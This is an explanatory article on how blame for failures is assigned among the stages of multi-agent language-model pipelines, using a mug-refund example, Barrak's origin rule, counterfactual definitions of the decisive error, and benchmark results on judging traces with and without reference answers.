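# Blame assignment in agent pipelines without ground truth: self-consistency, verifier agents and unit tests as runtime substitutes

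## Blame assignment in agent pipelines and the labels it needs

Blame assignment, which much of the research literature calls failure attribution, is the task of finding which part of a chain of AI agents caused a wrong result. An agent here is a large language model that works in a loop, reading its situation, reasoning, taking an action such as searching a database or running code, and reading the result, until the task is done. An agent pipeline runs several agents in sequence, each working on what the earlier ones produced. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty teams with agents in production or pilot use, and sixteen relied on workflows with a predefined structure. One of these systems, which prepares requests for insurance approval of medical care, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that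 order.

Each role in a pipeline is a stage. Each recorded action or message is a step, and one stage may take many steps. A run is one execution of the pipeline on one task, and the trace is its record. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), a trace holds the agent's reasoning at each step, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. The trace does not show whether the task succeeded. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent's trace ends with the announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

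### One pipeline, five runs

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a pipeline with three stages. A planner proposes an initial answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the task, and a critic reviews the executor's answer and may revise it. The user normally gets the critic's version.

Suppose a shop uses such a pipeline to answer refund questions. A customer bought eight mugs at $10 each, with 20 percent off the order, and has returned three. The shop refunds what the customer paid, so the right answer is $24. The easy mistake is to forget the discount and say $30.

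| Run | Planner | Executor | Critic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $30 | $30 | The planner's error passed through both later stages |
| B | $24 | $30 | $30 | The executor introduced the error |
| C | $24 | $24 | $30 | The critic introduced the error at the end |
| D | $30 | $24 | $30 | The executor repaired the error and the critic brought it back |
| E | $30 | $24 | $24 | The executor repaired the error and the run succeeded |

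A stage repairs an answer when it turns a wrong one right, and harms it when it turns a right one wrong. In four of these runs the customer sees the same $30. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) describe the same behavior in general terms in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: a later agent adopts an upstream error, corrects it, or overrides a correct answer with a wrong one. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that different mixtures of adoption and correction can have the same effect on the final answer. That effect alone therefore cannot identify the stage responsible.

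Real traces are harder to read than this one because later stages build on an error as well as repeat it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a financial report on Boeing in which the first stage puts the cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst stage calculates an 8.3 percent increase from the false figure, and a writer stage attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the text because it has no source documents and can check only for internal consistency. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o detected 72.0 percent of such errors at the first stage and 50.9 percent at the fourth. Giving the later stage better evidence does not always help. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that agents shift toward a predecessor's specific wrong answer even when they have enough evidence to correct it.

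Blame is also harder to assign when a mistake shows up long after it was made. Huo and colleagues write that in a trace of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Sometimes the surrounding software loses the information about the cause. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports a production system whose backup model provider had run out of free quota. The provider's response included this reason, but one layer of software wrapped the response in a generic gateway error, the next layer never read its contents, and the client passed on little more than a status code.

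### Four things that ground truth tells

"Ground truth" is a loose name for several trusted labels, and the owner of a pipeline may have some of them and lack others.

The most basic label is the outcome label, which records whether a run succeeded or failed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, includes it in the definition of the attribution task. The attribution function takes the system's configuration, the trace and the user's query, and returns an agent and a step if the run failed or the empty set if it succeeded. During development, the outcome label usually comes from a reference answer, which is known to be correct. Anthropic advises developers to write a reference solution for every test task, partly to prove that the grading works. Grading can be faulty, as it was on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected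 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on this benchmark, then 95 percent after researchers fixed the faults and gave the agent a less restrictive software scaffold.

At runtime the reference answer is usually missing because people mostly run pipelines on questions they haven't already answered. Pan and colleagues found that coding is a rare exception because compilers and test suites give quick feedback. Teams building AI agents for insurance learn of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals. Among the surveyed practitioners with deployed agents, 74 percent relied on people to check outputs. User complaints help little because, according to Anthropic, they are sparse, skewed toward severe problems and rarely informative about why something failed.

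*MemDoctor* (2026) shows that an outcome label can prompt a model to look for an error without revealing where the error began. It planted errors, including distorted values, in an agent's memory records. Without feedback on the outcome, the model examining its own work found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases. With feedback, it mostly blamed the stage that gave the answer, because the distorted record appeared to support that answer.

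Getting closer to the origin of an error requires knowing whether each stage's output was right. In Barrak's study, all tasks are multiple-choice questions and every stage emits one letter, so one reference answer per question is enough to grade the planner, the executor and the critic. In the mug example, each stage's answer can likewise be compared with $24. If a planner instead writes instructions ("look up the discount, then multiply"), there is no answer to compare, and developers need a reference plan or somebody's judgment of the plan. Ganguly and colleagues also extract an answer from each agent's output to label it right or wrong in their training and evaluation traces. For new traces they treat that label as unknown, and their method uses an estimated probability of error instead.

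However, a wrong output may not be the cause of the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines blame by whether correcting a mistake would make the run succeed. *Z*(τ) is 1 if the run with trace τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The test replaces the mistake that agent *i* made at step *t* with a correct action, keeps everything before it, and lets the later steps adjust, which produces a new trace τ′. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes are decisive, blame goes to the earliest.

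In run A, correcting any of the three stages would yield $24, so only the convention of blaming the earliest mistake singles out the planner. Read literally, the definition also makes the planner responsible in run D, since a correct plan followed by suitably adjusted steps leads to success. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses another definition, under which a blameworthy step must contain an error that no later step corrects. The executor did correct the planner's error, so under this definition the critic is responsible. Two careful people can thus blame different stages for one trace, and Qi and colleagues list the unsettled definition of the target among the field's main problems.

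Developers can often find out whether a corrected run would have succeeded if they have a test environment they can reset and a reference answer to check the new result against. The operator of a live system may be able to rerun the pipeline but cannot tell whether the second result is better than the first. The agents may also have changed outside systems, for instance by paying a refund. Because model outputs vary between runs, a second attempt can also succeed by luck.

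The last kind of ground truth is the attribution label, a trusted record of which stage or step caused a failure. Researchers score a blame method by how often it agrees with these labels. Labeling is slow. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert marked between 15 and 30 percent of the annotations as uncertain, and the experts disagreed on some of these until they discussed them and reached agreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) likewise required all three of its annotators to agree on every label.

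Other projects rely less on human annotators. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models voted on the root cause of 1,496 failed runs, and people reviewed only the 384 that the vote left unsettled. For another 346, two of the three models agreed and their answer was used. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against forcing annotators to agree and keeps their disagreement as information about the failure, which seems right for cases like run D. Benchmarks provide these labels during development, but live systems don't produce them, so operators have to sample and annotate their own systems' failures.

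### Barrak's statement of the problem

In October 2025, Barrak noted in a single sentence among the paper's threats to validity that blame assignment "assumes access to ground-truth labels, not always available at runtime", and that practical deployments would need proxies such as self-consistency checks, verifier agents or unit tests. The study computes blame from reference answers throughout.

A proxy is a signal available at runtime that stands in for a missing label. A self-consistency check asks a model the same question several times and treats agreement as a sign of correctness. For example, the shop could ask its executor for the refund ten times and count how often the answer is $24. A verifier agent is a model that judges another model's work, for instance by reading the order, the refund rule and the executor's answer. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and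 checks the result. If the executor writes code to compute refunds, a test might run that code on a half-price order and check that the refund is half the list price. A developer has to write down the correct result for that order in advance, so a unit test contains a little ground truth.

Any of these can replace the outcome label when applied to the final answer, or the judgment of a single stage when applied to that stage's output. Testing whether a correction would have saved the run also requires a replay, with the proxy grading the new ending. Attribution labels have no such replacement, because a team that scores its blame method against its own proxy learns only how much the two agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a related compromise in its code-quality benchmark. People scored 15 of the 54 items, and a model tuned to their scores labeled the other 39, so most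 of the benchmark measures agreement with a model.

A proxy's quality depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs it flags. A verifier that flags 80 of 100 wrong refunds and 45 of 900 right ones has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Neither number means much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything has a sensitivity of 100 percent. Measuring them requires a sample of outputs that someone has already labeled right or wrong.

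### What people do with blame

How accurate the proxy must be depends on how its verdict is used. Debugging requires the least accuracy, because a developer starts reading the trace at the suspected step and loses some reading time if the proxy picked the wrong step. A short list of candidates is nearly as useful as a single answer.

The decision to replace a model depends on many runs. Barrak uses counts of errors, repairs and harms to decide which model should plan, which should execute and which should criticize. These counts can be useful even if individual verdicts are unreliable, provided that the mistakes are not biased toward one stage. *MemDoctor* observed such a bias, a tendency to blame the stage that answers. An operator who followed it would keep replacing the last model in the chain while the faulty one stayed in place. Experimental design can remove some of the doubt. *Reviewer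 Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) had an executor solve each problem once and gave the same solution to every reviewer, so that differences between conditions came from the reviewer. The study left out a planner because another stage would have made attribution harder.

Stopping or retrying a run while it is under way demands much more, because the intervention can ruin work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this with a critic that predicts failure and then either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

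*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). The critic was accurate: its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.94. On a question-answering benchmark it nevertheless cut one model's success rate from 64 percent to about 38. On simulated household tasks, a pilot of 50 tasks gave *r* ≈ 12 percent and *d* ≈ 56 percent, hence a threshold of about 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, and there intervention did help, by 2.8 percentage points in the full test of the warning method. The lesson carries over to retrying from a blamed step, although the experiment tested predictions of failure rather than blame. For a pipeline that is right nine times in ten, *p* is 10 percent, and the intervention pays only if its rescue rate is more than nine times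 its spoiling rate. Estimating any of these quantities takes outcome labels, at least for a pilot.

Verdicts can also be used for training, where their effects last longer. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) has a reviewer mark each step of a customer-service agent as a pass or a misstep, and uses the written critiques as training material. In one version, the reviewer doesn't see the reference solution and has only the conversation, the company's policy and the tool descriptions, which is all the agent had. If this reviewer marks sound steps as missteps, the agent learns to avoid those steps. Huo and colleagues warn that agents which learn from their own traces can pick up skills that are wrong or that contradict each other. In training, a team can discard every doubtful verdict and use the rest. A live run doesn't allow this, because the customer with three returned mugs is waiting for an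 answer about a particular refund.

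## Assigning blame when the right answer is known

When the reference answer is known, a few comparisons are enough to assign blame. Barrak sets them out as an algorithm for the pipeline of planner, executor and critic. Given a question *x* with reference answer *y*, the planner answers *P* from *x* alone, the executor answers *E* after seeing *x* and *P*, and the critic answers *C* after seeing *x*, *P* and *E*. The pipeline publishes *C*, or the most recent earlier answer if the critic returned nothing.

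Only then does *y* come in. The algorithm compares it with the stages' answers and sets five flags:

- planner error, if *P* ≠ *y*
- executor repair, if *P* ≠ *y* and *E* = *y*
- executor harm, if *P* = *y* and *E* ≠ *y*
- critic repair, if *E* ≠ *y* and *C* = *y*
- critic harm, if *E* = *y* and *C* ≠ *y*

The last lines find the origin of the error. If the published answer equals *y*, no agent is the origin. Otherwise, the origin is the critic if the executor was right and the critic wrong, the executor if the planner was right and the executor wrong, and the planner in all other cases.

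Three answers that can each be right or wrong make eight patterns. Five of them occurred in the mug example.

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Flags | Origin | Mug run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | none | none | |
| right | right | wrong | critic harm | critic | C |
| right | wrong | right | executor harm, critic repair | none | |
| right | wrong | wrong | executor harm | executor | B |
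| wrong | right | right | planner error, executor repair | none | E |
| wrong | right | wrong | planner error, executor repair, critic harm | critic | D |
| wrong | wrong | right | planner error, critic repair | none | |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | planner error | planner | A |

In all four failures, blame goes to the stage that began the final unbroken series of wrong answers. Stated this way, the rule also works for pipelines with more than three stages. It takes little compute and always assigns the same blame for the same answers, because it doesn't require rerunning the pipeline or judging any stage's reasoning.

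The code needs to handle missing answers carefully. If the executor is right and the critic returns nothing, the user gets the right answer, but a program that treats a blank as unequal to *y* will wrongly record a harm by the critic.

### Three wrong answers

The algorithm is weakest in the bottom row of the table, where it can't distinguish an executor that copied the planner's mistake from one that made its own, because it compares answers only with *y*, not with each other.

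In a sixth run, run F, for the same customer, the planner omits the discount and outputs $30. The executor applies the discount but refunds the five mugs the customer kept instead of the three returned, and outputs $40. The critic approves $40. All three answers are wrong, so the planner gets the blame, although the customer sees a figure that the planner never proposed.

Recording whether *E* equals *P* would catch this case without another model run. A match wouldn't prove that the executor copied the planner's answer, because two models can independently pick the same tempting wrong option on a multiple-choice test. To find out whether it copied, a developer would have to run the executor without showing it the planner's answer.

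### The study's numbers

Barrak applied the algorithm to 673 multiple-choice questions: 127 about programming (PythonIO), 283 about logic (LogiQA) and 263 from standardized exams (AGIEval). Three models, all since superseded, filled the three roles in eight different configurations. They were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls version 3.5 in one place and version 4 in others. The planners gave wrong answers at these rates:

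| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35% | 0.79% | 15.19% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.43% | 3.94% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 40.49% | 11.02% | 28.62% |

On AGIEval, Gemini planned in three configurations and was wrong in 58 of 789 runs. GPT-4o planned in two configurations and was wrong in 213 of 526 runs.

The repair and harm rates are harder to interpret. Barrak describes the repair rate as how often an agent corrects an error from the previous stage, which suggests dividing repairs by the errors the agent received. But the published percentages match whole numbers of repairs divided by all the AGIEval runs in which the model held the role, including runs with nothing to repair. For example, Claude's 10.01 percent as executor is 79 repairs in 789 runs.

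The paper's table labels the rates as covering all experiments, but the counts match the results for AGIEval alone. Planners made 377 errors on AGIEval. Executors repaired 101 answers and harmed 11, leaving 287 wrong. Critics then repaired 78 and harmed 19, leaving 228. Barrak's reported accuracies for the eight configurations on AGIEval also imply exactly 228 failed runs.

Dividing by runs makes a model look like a poor corrector if it works behind a good planner. The same counts allow a fairer comparison:

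| Role and model | Repairs | Published repair rate | Wrong answers received | Share of these repaired | Published harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, Claude | 79 | 10.01% | about 161 | about 49% | 0.25% |
| Executor, GPT-4o | 12 | 2.28% | about 142 | about 8% | 1.33% |
| Executor, Gemini | 10 | 1.27% | about 74 | about 14% | 0.25% |
| Critic, GPT-4o | 41 | 5.20% | 134 | 31% | 0.89% |
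| Critic, Claude | 16 | 3.04% | 68 | 24% | 1.90% |
| Critic, Gemini | 21 | 2.66% | 85 | 25% | 0.25% |

The critics' figures follow from the final accuracies. The executors' figures depend on the assumption that a planner errs equally often in each of its configurations, which is reasonable because the planner sees only the question.

As a critic, Gemini repaired about the same share of the errors it received as Claude did and caused far fewer harms, which counts against Barrak's conclusion that Gemini is a weak corrector. As an executor, Gemini only followed Claude or another copy of itself, so it had about half as many errors to repair as GPT-4o. It repaired a larger share of them, but 10 and 12 repairs are too few to rank the two models. The shares also aren't fully comparable, because the questions that a strong planner gets wrong are probably harder to repair. Claude's lead as an executor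 is large enough to hold despite most of these doubts, although one of its three planners was GPT-4o, whose many errors may have been easy to repair.

Barrak recommends using Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. Gemini in all three roles was at least as accurate on every benchmark (for example, 93.54 percent against 92.40 percent on AGIEval), so the argument for the mixed pipeline depends on its lower cost.

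The paper's other main finding is that most failures start with the planner. Of the 228 failed runs on AGIEval, critics spoiled a right answer in 19 and executors in at most 11. That leaves at least 198 runs, or 87 percent, blamed on the planner, and in all of them all three answers were wrong, which is the bottom row of the table of patterns. The paper doesn't report how often the wrong answers differed. Some of the questions were probably too hard for any of the stages. With Gemini in all three roles, 17 runs failed, compared with 20 when Gemini answered alone. When one model fails the same question three times, we learn little about planning by blaming the planner.

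### Where the accuracy gains came from

Barrak also compared these pipelines with simpler ones that passed answers along without the structured format or the blame records. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.42 percent in the simpler pipeline to 97.64 percent in the structured one. With GPT-4o in all three, accuracy on AGIEval rose from 57.41 to 77.19 percent. In other configurations accuracy changed little, and in a few it fell slightly.

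The blame function can't have caused these gains, because no stage receives *y* or the flags. Barrak credits the structured handoff, in which each stage's output is validated and passed on in a consistent format. But much of the gain appeared before any handoff. Claude answered 53.54 percent of the PythonIO questions correctly when working alone and 96.06 percent as a planner, although it received only the question in both cases. The prompt or the required answer format therefore probably explains a large part of the difference, and the study doesn't separate their effects from the handoff's. An operator without reference answers can still use the structured format and would lose only the blame records.

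### The decisive error

Barrak's function records what happened. Two other definitions depend on what would have happened if a stage had acted differently.

One is the decisive error of Zhang and colleagues, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. With *Z* again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and τ(*i*, *t*) for the trace that results from correcting agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*, it is the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* for which

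*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends heavily on what the later agents do after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later agents' actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this assumes the rest of the run goes well, so the first mistake is nearly always decisive. If the later agents behave as they normally would, one of them may make an independent mistake that ruins the corrected run.

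Under this more realistic reading, the answer depends on which model continues the run. Liao and Liang (2026) measured this effect in *Repairs for Whom?*, using failed runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks. They defined the net gain of each possible correction as the chance of success after the corrected action minus the chance after the original action, since the original action may also lead to success on another try. When a 14-billion-parameter model continued the runs instead, the corrections that looked best were worse for the smaller model by 25 percentage points of success, because the larger model could recover from situations in which the smaller one got stuck. Liao and Liang conclude that a label based on corrections should name the model assumed to continue the run, including its training version.

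Sometimes no single correction would make the run succeed. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to such cases by blaming the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a finer measure than a *Z* of 0 or 1, such as a partial score or a probability of success.

The labels in Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Who&When, follow the formula only loosely. The experts judged the traces by reading them, without rerunning anything. Under their guidelines, they had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which isn't necessarily the agent that made the earliest decisive one. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

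### The point at which failure becomes inevitable

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* looks for the moment when the run was lost. Let τ≤*t* be the trace up to step *t*, and let Ω be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reverse of *Z*. The failure step is

*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(τ≤*t* followed by τ′) = 0 for every feasible continuation τ′ },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at *t*\*. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* gives the example of an agent that invents a fact, followed two steps later by a verifier whose job is to detect such inventions. If the verifier misses it, the verifier is responsible, because until then the run could still have recovered.

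The formula does not specify which continuations are feasible. If they include any answer a model could in principle output, no failure in Barrak's pipeline is inevitable until the critic has answered. The critic is then responsible for all four kinds of failure, and the verdict is uninformative. The example suggests a narrower reading, in which a continuation is feasible if the later stages do their own jobs with the information they have. The reviewer who approved the false Boeing figures had no source documents and so could not feasibly have corrected them, which moves the blame back to an earlier stage. Applying this reading takes judgment. Before discussing their differences, the benchmark's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

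The vocabulary is not settled either. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses "decisive error" for an action that makes failure inevitable. This is closer to the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* than to Zhang and colleagues'.

Probabilities make both ideas measurable. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define *V*(*h*ₜ) as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from its history *h*ₜ after step *t* with its remaining budget of steps. The loss at a step is

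Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. The point of no return is the first step from which *V* stays at or below 0.15, with a statistical margin for error. On a failed run the losses add up to the chance of success at the start, so each step can also receive a share of the responsibility.

In 47 failed runs of a coding agent, Shen and colleagues found that the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, so the two definitions pick out different steps in practice. In 30 of those runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the loss, so blaming any one step would misdescribe what happened.

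### One run, three verdicts

Run F shows how far the rules can diverge. The planner output $30, the executor output $40, and the critic approved $40. Suppose the executor takes the number of mugs from the wrong field of the order record regardless of the planner's output, and the critic can access that record but checks only the multiplication.

Barrak's function assigns the error to the planner, because all three answers are wrong. The decisive error can be found by correcting one agent's answer and letting the others work as usual. With the planner's answer corrected to $24, the run still fails because the executor reads the wrong field and answers $40. Correcting the executor's answer instead leads the critic to approve $24, so the executor made the decisive error. The run could still have recovered at that point, since the critic had the record and was supposed to check the order, so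 failure became inevitable only when the critic approved $40.

| Rule | Stage responsible in run F | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Barrak's origin rule | Planner | The reference answer, to compare with the answer of each stage |
| Decisive error, with later stages working as usual | Executor | The outcome of the run, a correct replacement for the suspected action, and the outcome of the changed run |
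| Earliest inevitable failure | Critic | The outcome of the run and of its possible continuations, and a statement of what each stage was supposed to check |

If we assume that the later steps go well, as a literal reading of Zhang and colleagues requires, the decisive error moves to the planner. With invented probabilities, *V* might be 0.9 at the start, 0.8 after the planner, 0.3 after the executor and 0 after the critic. The executor then causes the largest drop, 0.5 of the initial 0.9, and the critic's approval is the point of no return.

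A developer could have fixed this run by correcting how the executor reads the order or by having the critic check the record. Improving the planner would not have helped, yet Barrak's rule, the only one of the three that needs no hypothetical run, blames the planner. The rule is more useful when later stages tend to follow earlier ones, because correcting the stage it names then usually corrects the result.

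People who apply no formal rule disagree in similar ways. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three expert annotators independently marked every step of 289 runs and disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. They often had different ideas of what counted as a correct run. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

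### Shared responsibility

All three rules blame a single stage, which is sometimes the wrong kind of answer. Older theory instead gives each agent a blame score. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several scoring methods. One measures how much the team would gain if only one agent improved, so it assigns very little blame when several agents would have to change together.

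Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, grade responsibility with a formula from the philosophy of causation. For a set *X* of messages whose change would have averted the outcome, with another set *W* held as it was, the degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|).

If either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, both have to change to prevent it, so each gets a share of ½. An agent that should have intervened but stayed silent can also have a share. In 58.7 percent of the traces in Who&When, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and wasn't the agent labeled as responsible. The definitions of decisive error and inevitable failure are most likely to give different answers in these cases.

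Du and Chen also built a pipeline for school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. They planted faults in it, and in 138 of 145 failures a solver and the aggregator shared the responsibility. This result depends on the duty they gave the aggregator. When they changed only the list of duties and not the facts of an incident, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 percent of cases.

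Whether an agent kept to its duties can often be checked without a reference answer. An executor whose working gives $24 but whose final answer is $30 has contradicted itself, and the trace alone shows this. An executor that misunderstands the refund policy and reasons consistently from the misunderstanding has broken no such duty. Du and Chen call this an honest error and prove that, where such errors can occur, no standard based on the record alone can clear every agent that kept to its duties and also catch every wrong output that caused a failure. Catching honest errors as well requires knowing the correct answer, in this case $24.

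## How much accuracy is lost when the answer is withheld

Researchers have measured how much the reference answer helps by giving a language model the same failed runs with and without it, then counting how often the model names the agent and the step recorded in the attribution label. In most of these comparisons, the answer raises accuracy by a few percentage points. But all the runs had failed, so the model only had to find where. The operator of a live system doesn't know which runs failed, and that information turns out to be harder to replace.

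### The same failures, judged twice

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025 on the 184 failed runs of Who&When, with GPT-4o as the judge. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, and people designed the team for the other 58. The judge used three methods. In all-at-once judging, it read the whole trace and named the culprit. In step-by-step judging, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered the decisive error. In binary search, it chose the half of the trace it thought contained the error, then kept halving what remained in the same way until one step was left.

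Step-by-step judging lost the most accuracy in finding the faulty step when the answer was withheld. On the algorithm-generated runs, its accuracy fell from 25.51 to 15.31 percent. The loss in accuracy in finding the responsible agent varied widely by method. On the same runs, binary search fell from 44.13 to 30.11 percent and step-by-step judging from 35.20 to 26.02 percent, but all-at-once judging fell only from 54.3 to 51.1 percent.

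Withholding the answer did not always lower accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they write that the answer always helps. Without it, all-at-once judging named the right step slightly more often on the algorithm-generated runs (13.53 percent against 12.50), and so did step-by-step judging on the hand-crafted ones (8.77 against 7.02). Binary search scored 6.90 percent on the hand-crafted runs either way. The two reversals amount to a run or two each, so they are not evidence that the answer does harm. The judges found so few of the errors even with the answer that withholding it could not lower their accuracy much.

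TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, gave more regular results. Its 220 failed runs come from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent, whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. The comparison included the three methods above, an agent judge that can search the trace, and a version of that judge that can also replay the run from a suspected step. The percentages are averages over the three systems.

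| Judging method | Right agent, with answer | Right agent, without | Right step, with answer | Right step, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 58.0 | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 37.4 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 54.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Agent searching the trace | 65.9 | 59.1 | 30.3 | 26.1 |
| The same agent with replay | 66.7 | 60.6 | 33.3 | 27.6 |

Every method was less accurate without the answer, losing 4 to 6 points at identifying the faulty step and up to 7 at identifying the faulty agent. The replaying agent lost the most on steps, 5.7 points, although *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that replay partly makes up for the missing answer. It was still the most accurate method because its accuracy with the answer had been higher.

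*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a larger set of nine methods, including its own, SOAP, on Who&When using the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right step.

| Method | How it looks for the error | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Algorithm-generated, without | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, without |
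|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Judge reads the whole trace | 21.2 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Step by step | Judge reads one step at a time | 17.5 | 10.6 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| Binary search | Judge keeps halving the trace | 2.1 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| CORRECT | Judge looks up known error patterns | 32.3 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| CHIEF | Judge builds a graph of causes | 30.7 | 28.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| ErrorProbe | An analyzer proposes, a verifier checks | 40.7 | 39.7 | 19.5 | 21.8 |
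| StepFinder | Classifier trained on corrupted traces | 18.5 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| OAT | Looks for departures from successful runs | 22.1 | 16.7 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| SOAP | Looks for unusual steps among failed runs | 43.4 | 47.6 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

Providing the answer raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points on the algorithm-generated runs and did not change the average on the hand-crafted ones. The test sets held half of each collection, about 63 algorithm-generated runs and 29 hand-crafted ones. One hand-crafted run therefore changes accuracy by 3.4 points, and none of the differences in the last two columns is that large. The choice of method mattered far more than the answer, since accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs without the answer ranged from 2.7 to 47.6 percent across methods.

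The effect is probably small partly because the answer helps the judge see what is wrong with the final output, but the mistake often happened earlier in the run. In the mug example, a judge that knows the refund should be $24 can immediately spot the error in an executor's output of $30. Knowing the answer helps less with a planner that wrote only instructions, because the judge still has to notice that they leave out the discount. A capable judge can also work out the $24 from the order and the refund policy, in which case it loses nothing when the answer is withheld. If so, the loss should be greatest on tasks that the judge can't solve itself.

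### How SOAP finds a step without the answer

The most accurate method in that table does no reasoning about the answer at all. SOAP starts from a collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty steps. A language model reads each step, and SOAP records the model's internal representation of it, a vector *v*. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main directions in which these vectors vary describe ordinary behavior. SOAP selects a band of these directions and computes *q*, the average squared projection of *v* onto them. The step's score is

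*S* = 1 / (*q* + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly gets a high score.

That score alone tends to pick steps that are too late. An agent that clicks the wrong link may spend the next ten steps trying to recover, and those attempts look stranger than the click. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

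*S̃*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ.

Here *B*ᵢ is the average score of the steps after step *i*, each weighted by the model's attention from that step to step *i*, and γ is between 0 and 1. This correction raised accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 39.2 to 47.6 percent.

In the condition with the answer, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues added the answer to the task description that the model reads before each step. This changes the vectors but gives SOAP no way to compare a step with the answer, so it isn't surprising that accuracy didn't rise.

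SOAP needs some attribution labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the band, the model layers and γ on a fifth of the runs (about 25 of the algorithm-generated ones), whose faulty steps they knew. An operator would have to annotate a similar number or trust settings chosen on someone else's system. The method still worked when the reference collection came from one set of runs and the test runs from another. A collection of hand-crafted Who&When runs gave 21.0 percent on TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, against 23.2 percent for a collection from the same system.

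Some researchers no longer include a condition with the answer. *BLADE* (2026), for example, withholds it from every method under comparison.

### Missing inputs cost more than a missing answer

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also tested a judge that had the answer but an incomplete log. A full TraceElephant log contains each agent's output, its input (instructions, earlier messages and other context) and system metadata, such as the agents' roles and tools. Who&When logs contain mostly outputs.

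| What the searching agent had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log and answer | 66% | 30% |
| Answer, but no metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Answer, but no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Answer, but neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |
| Full log, but no answer | 59% | 26% |

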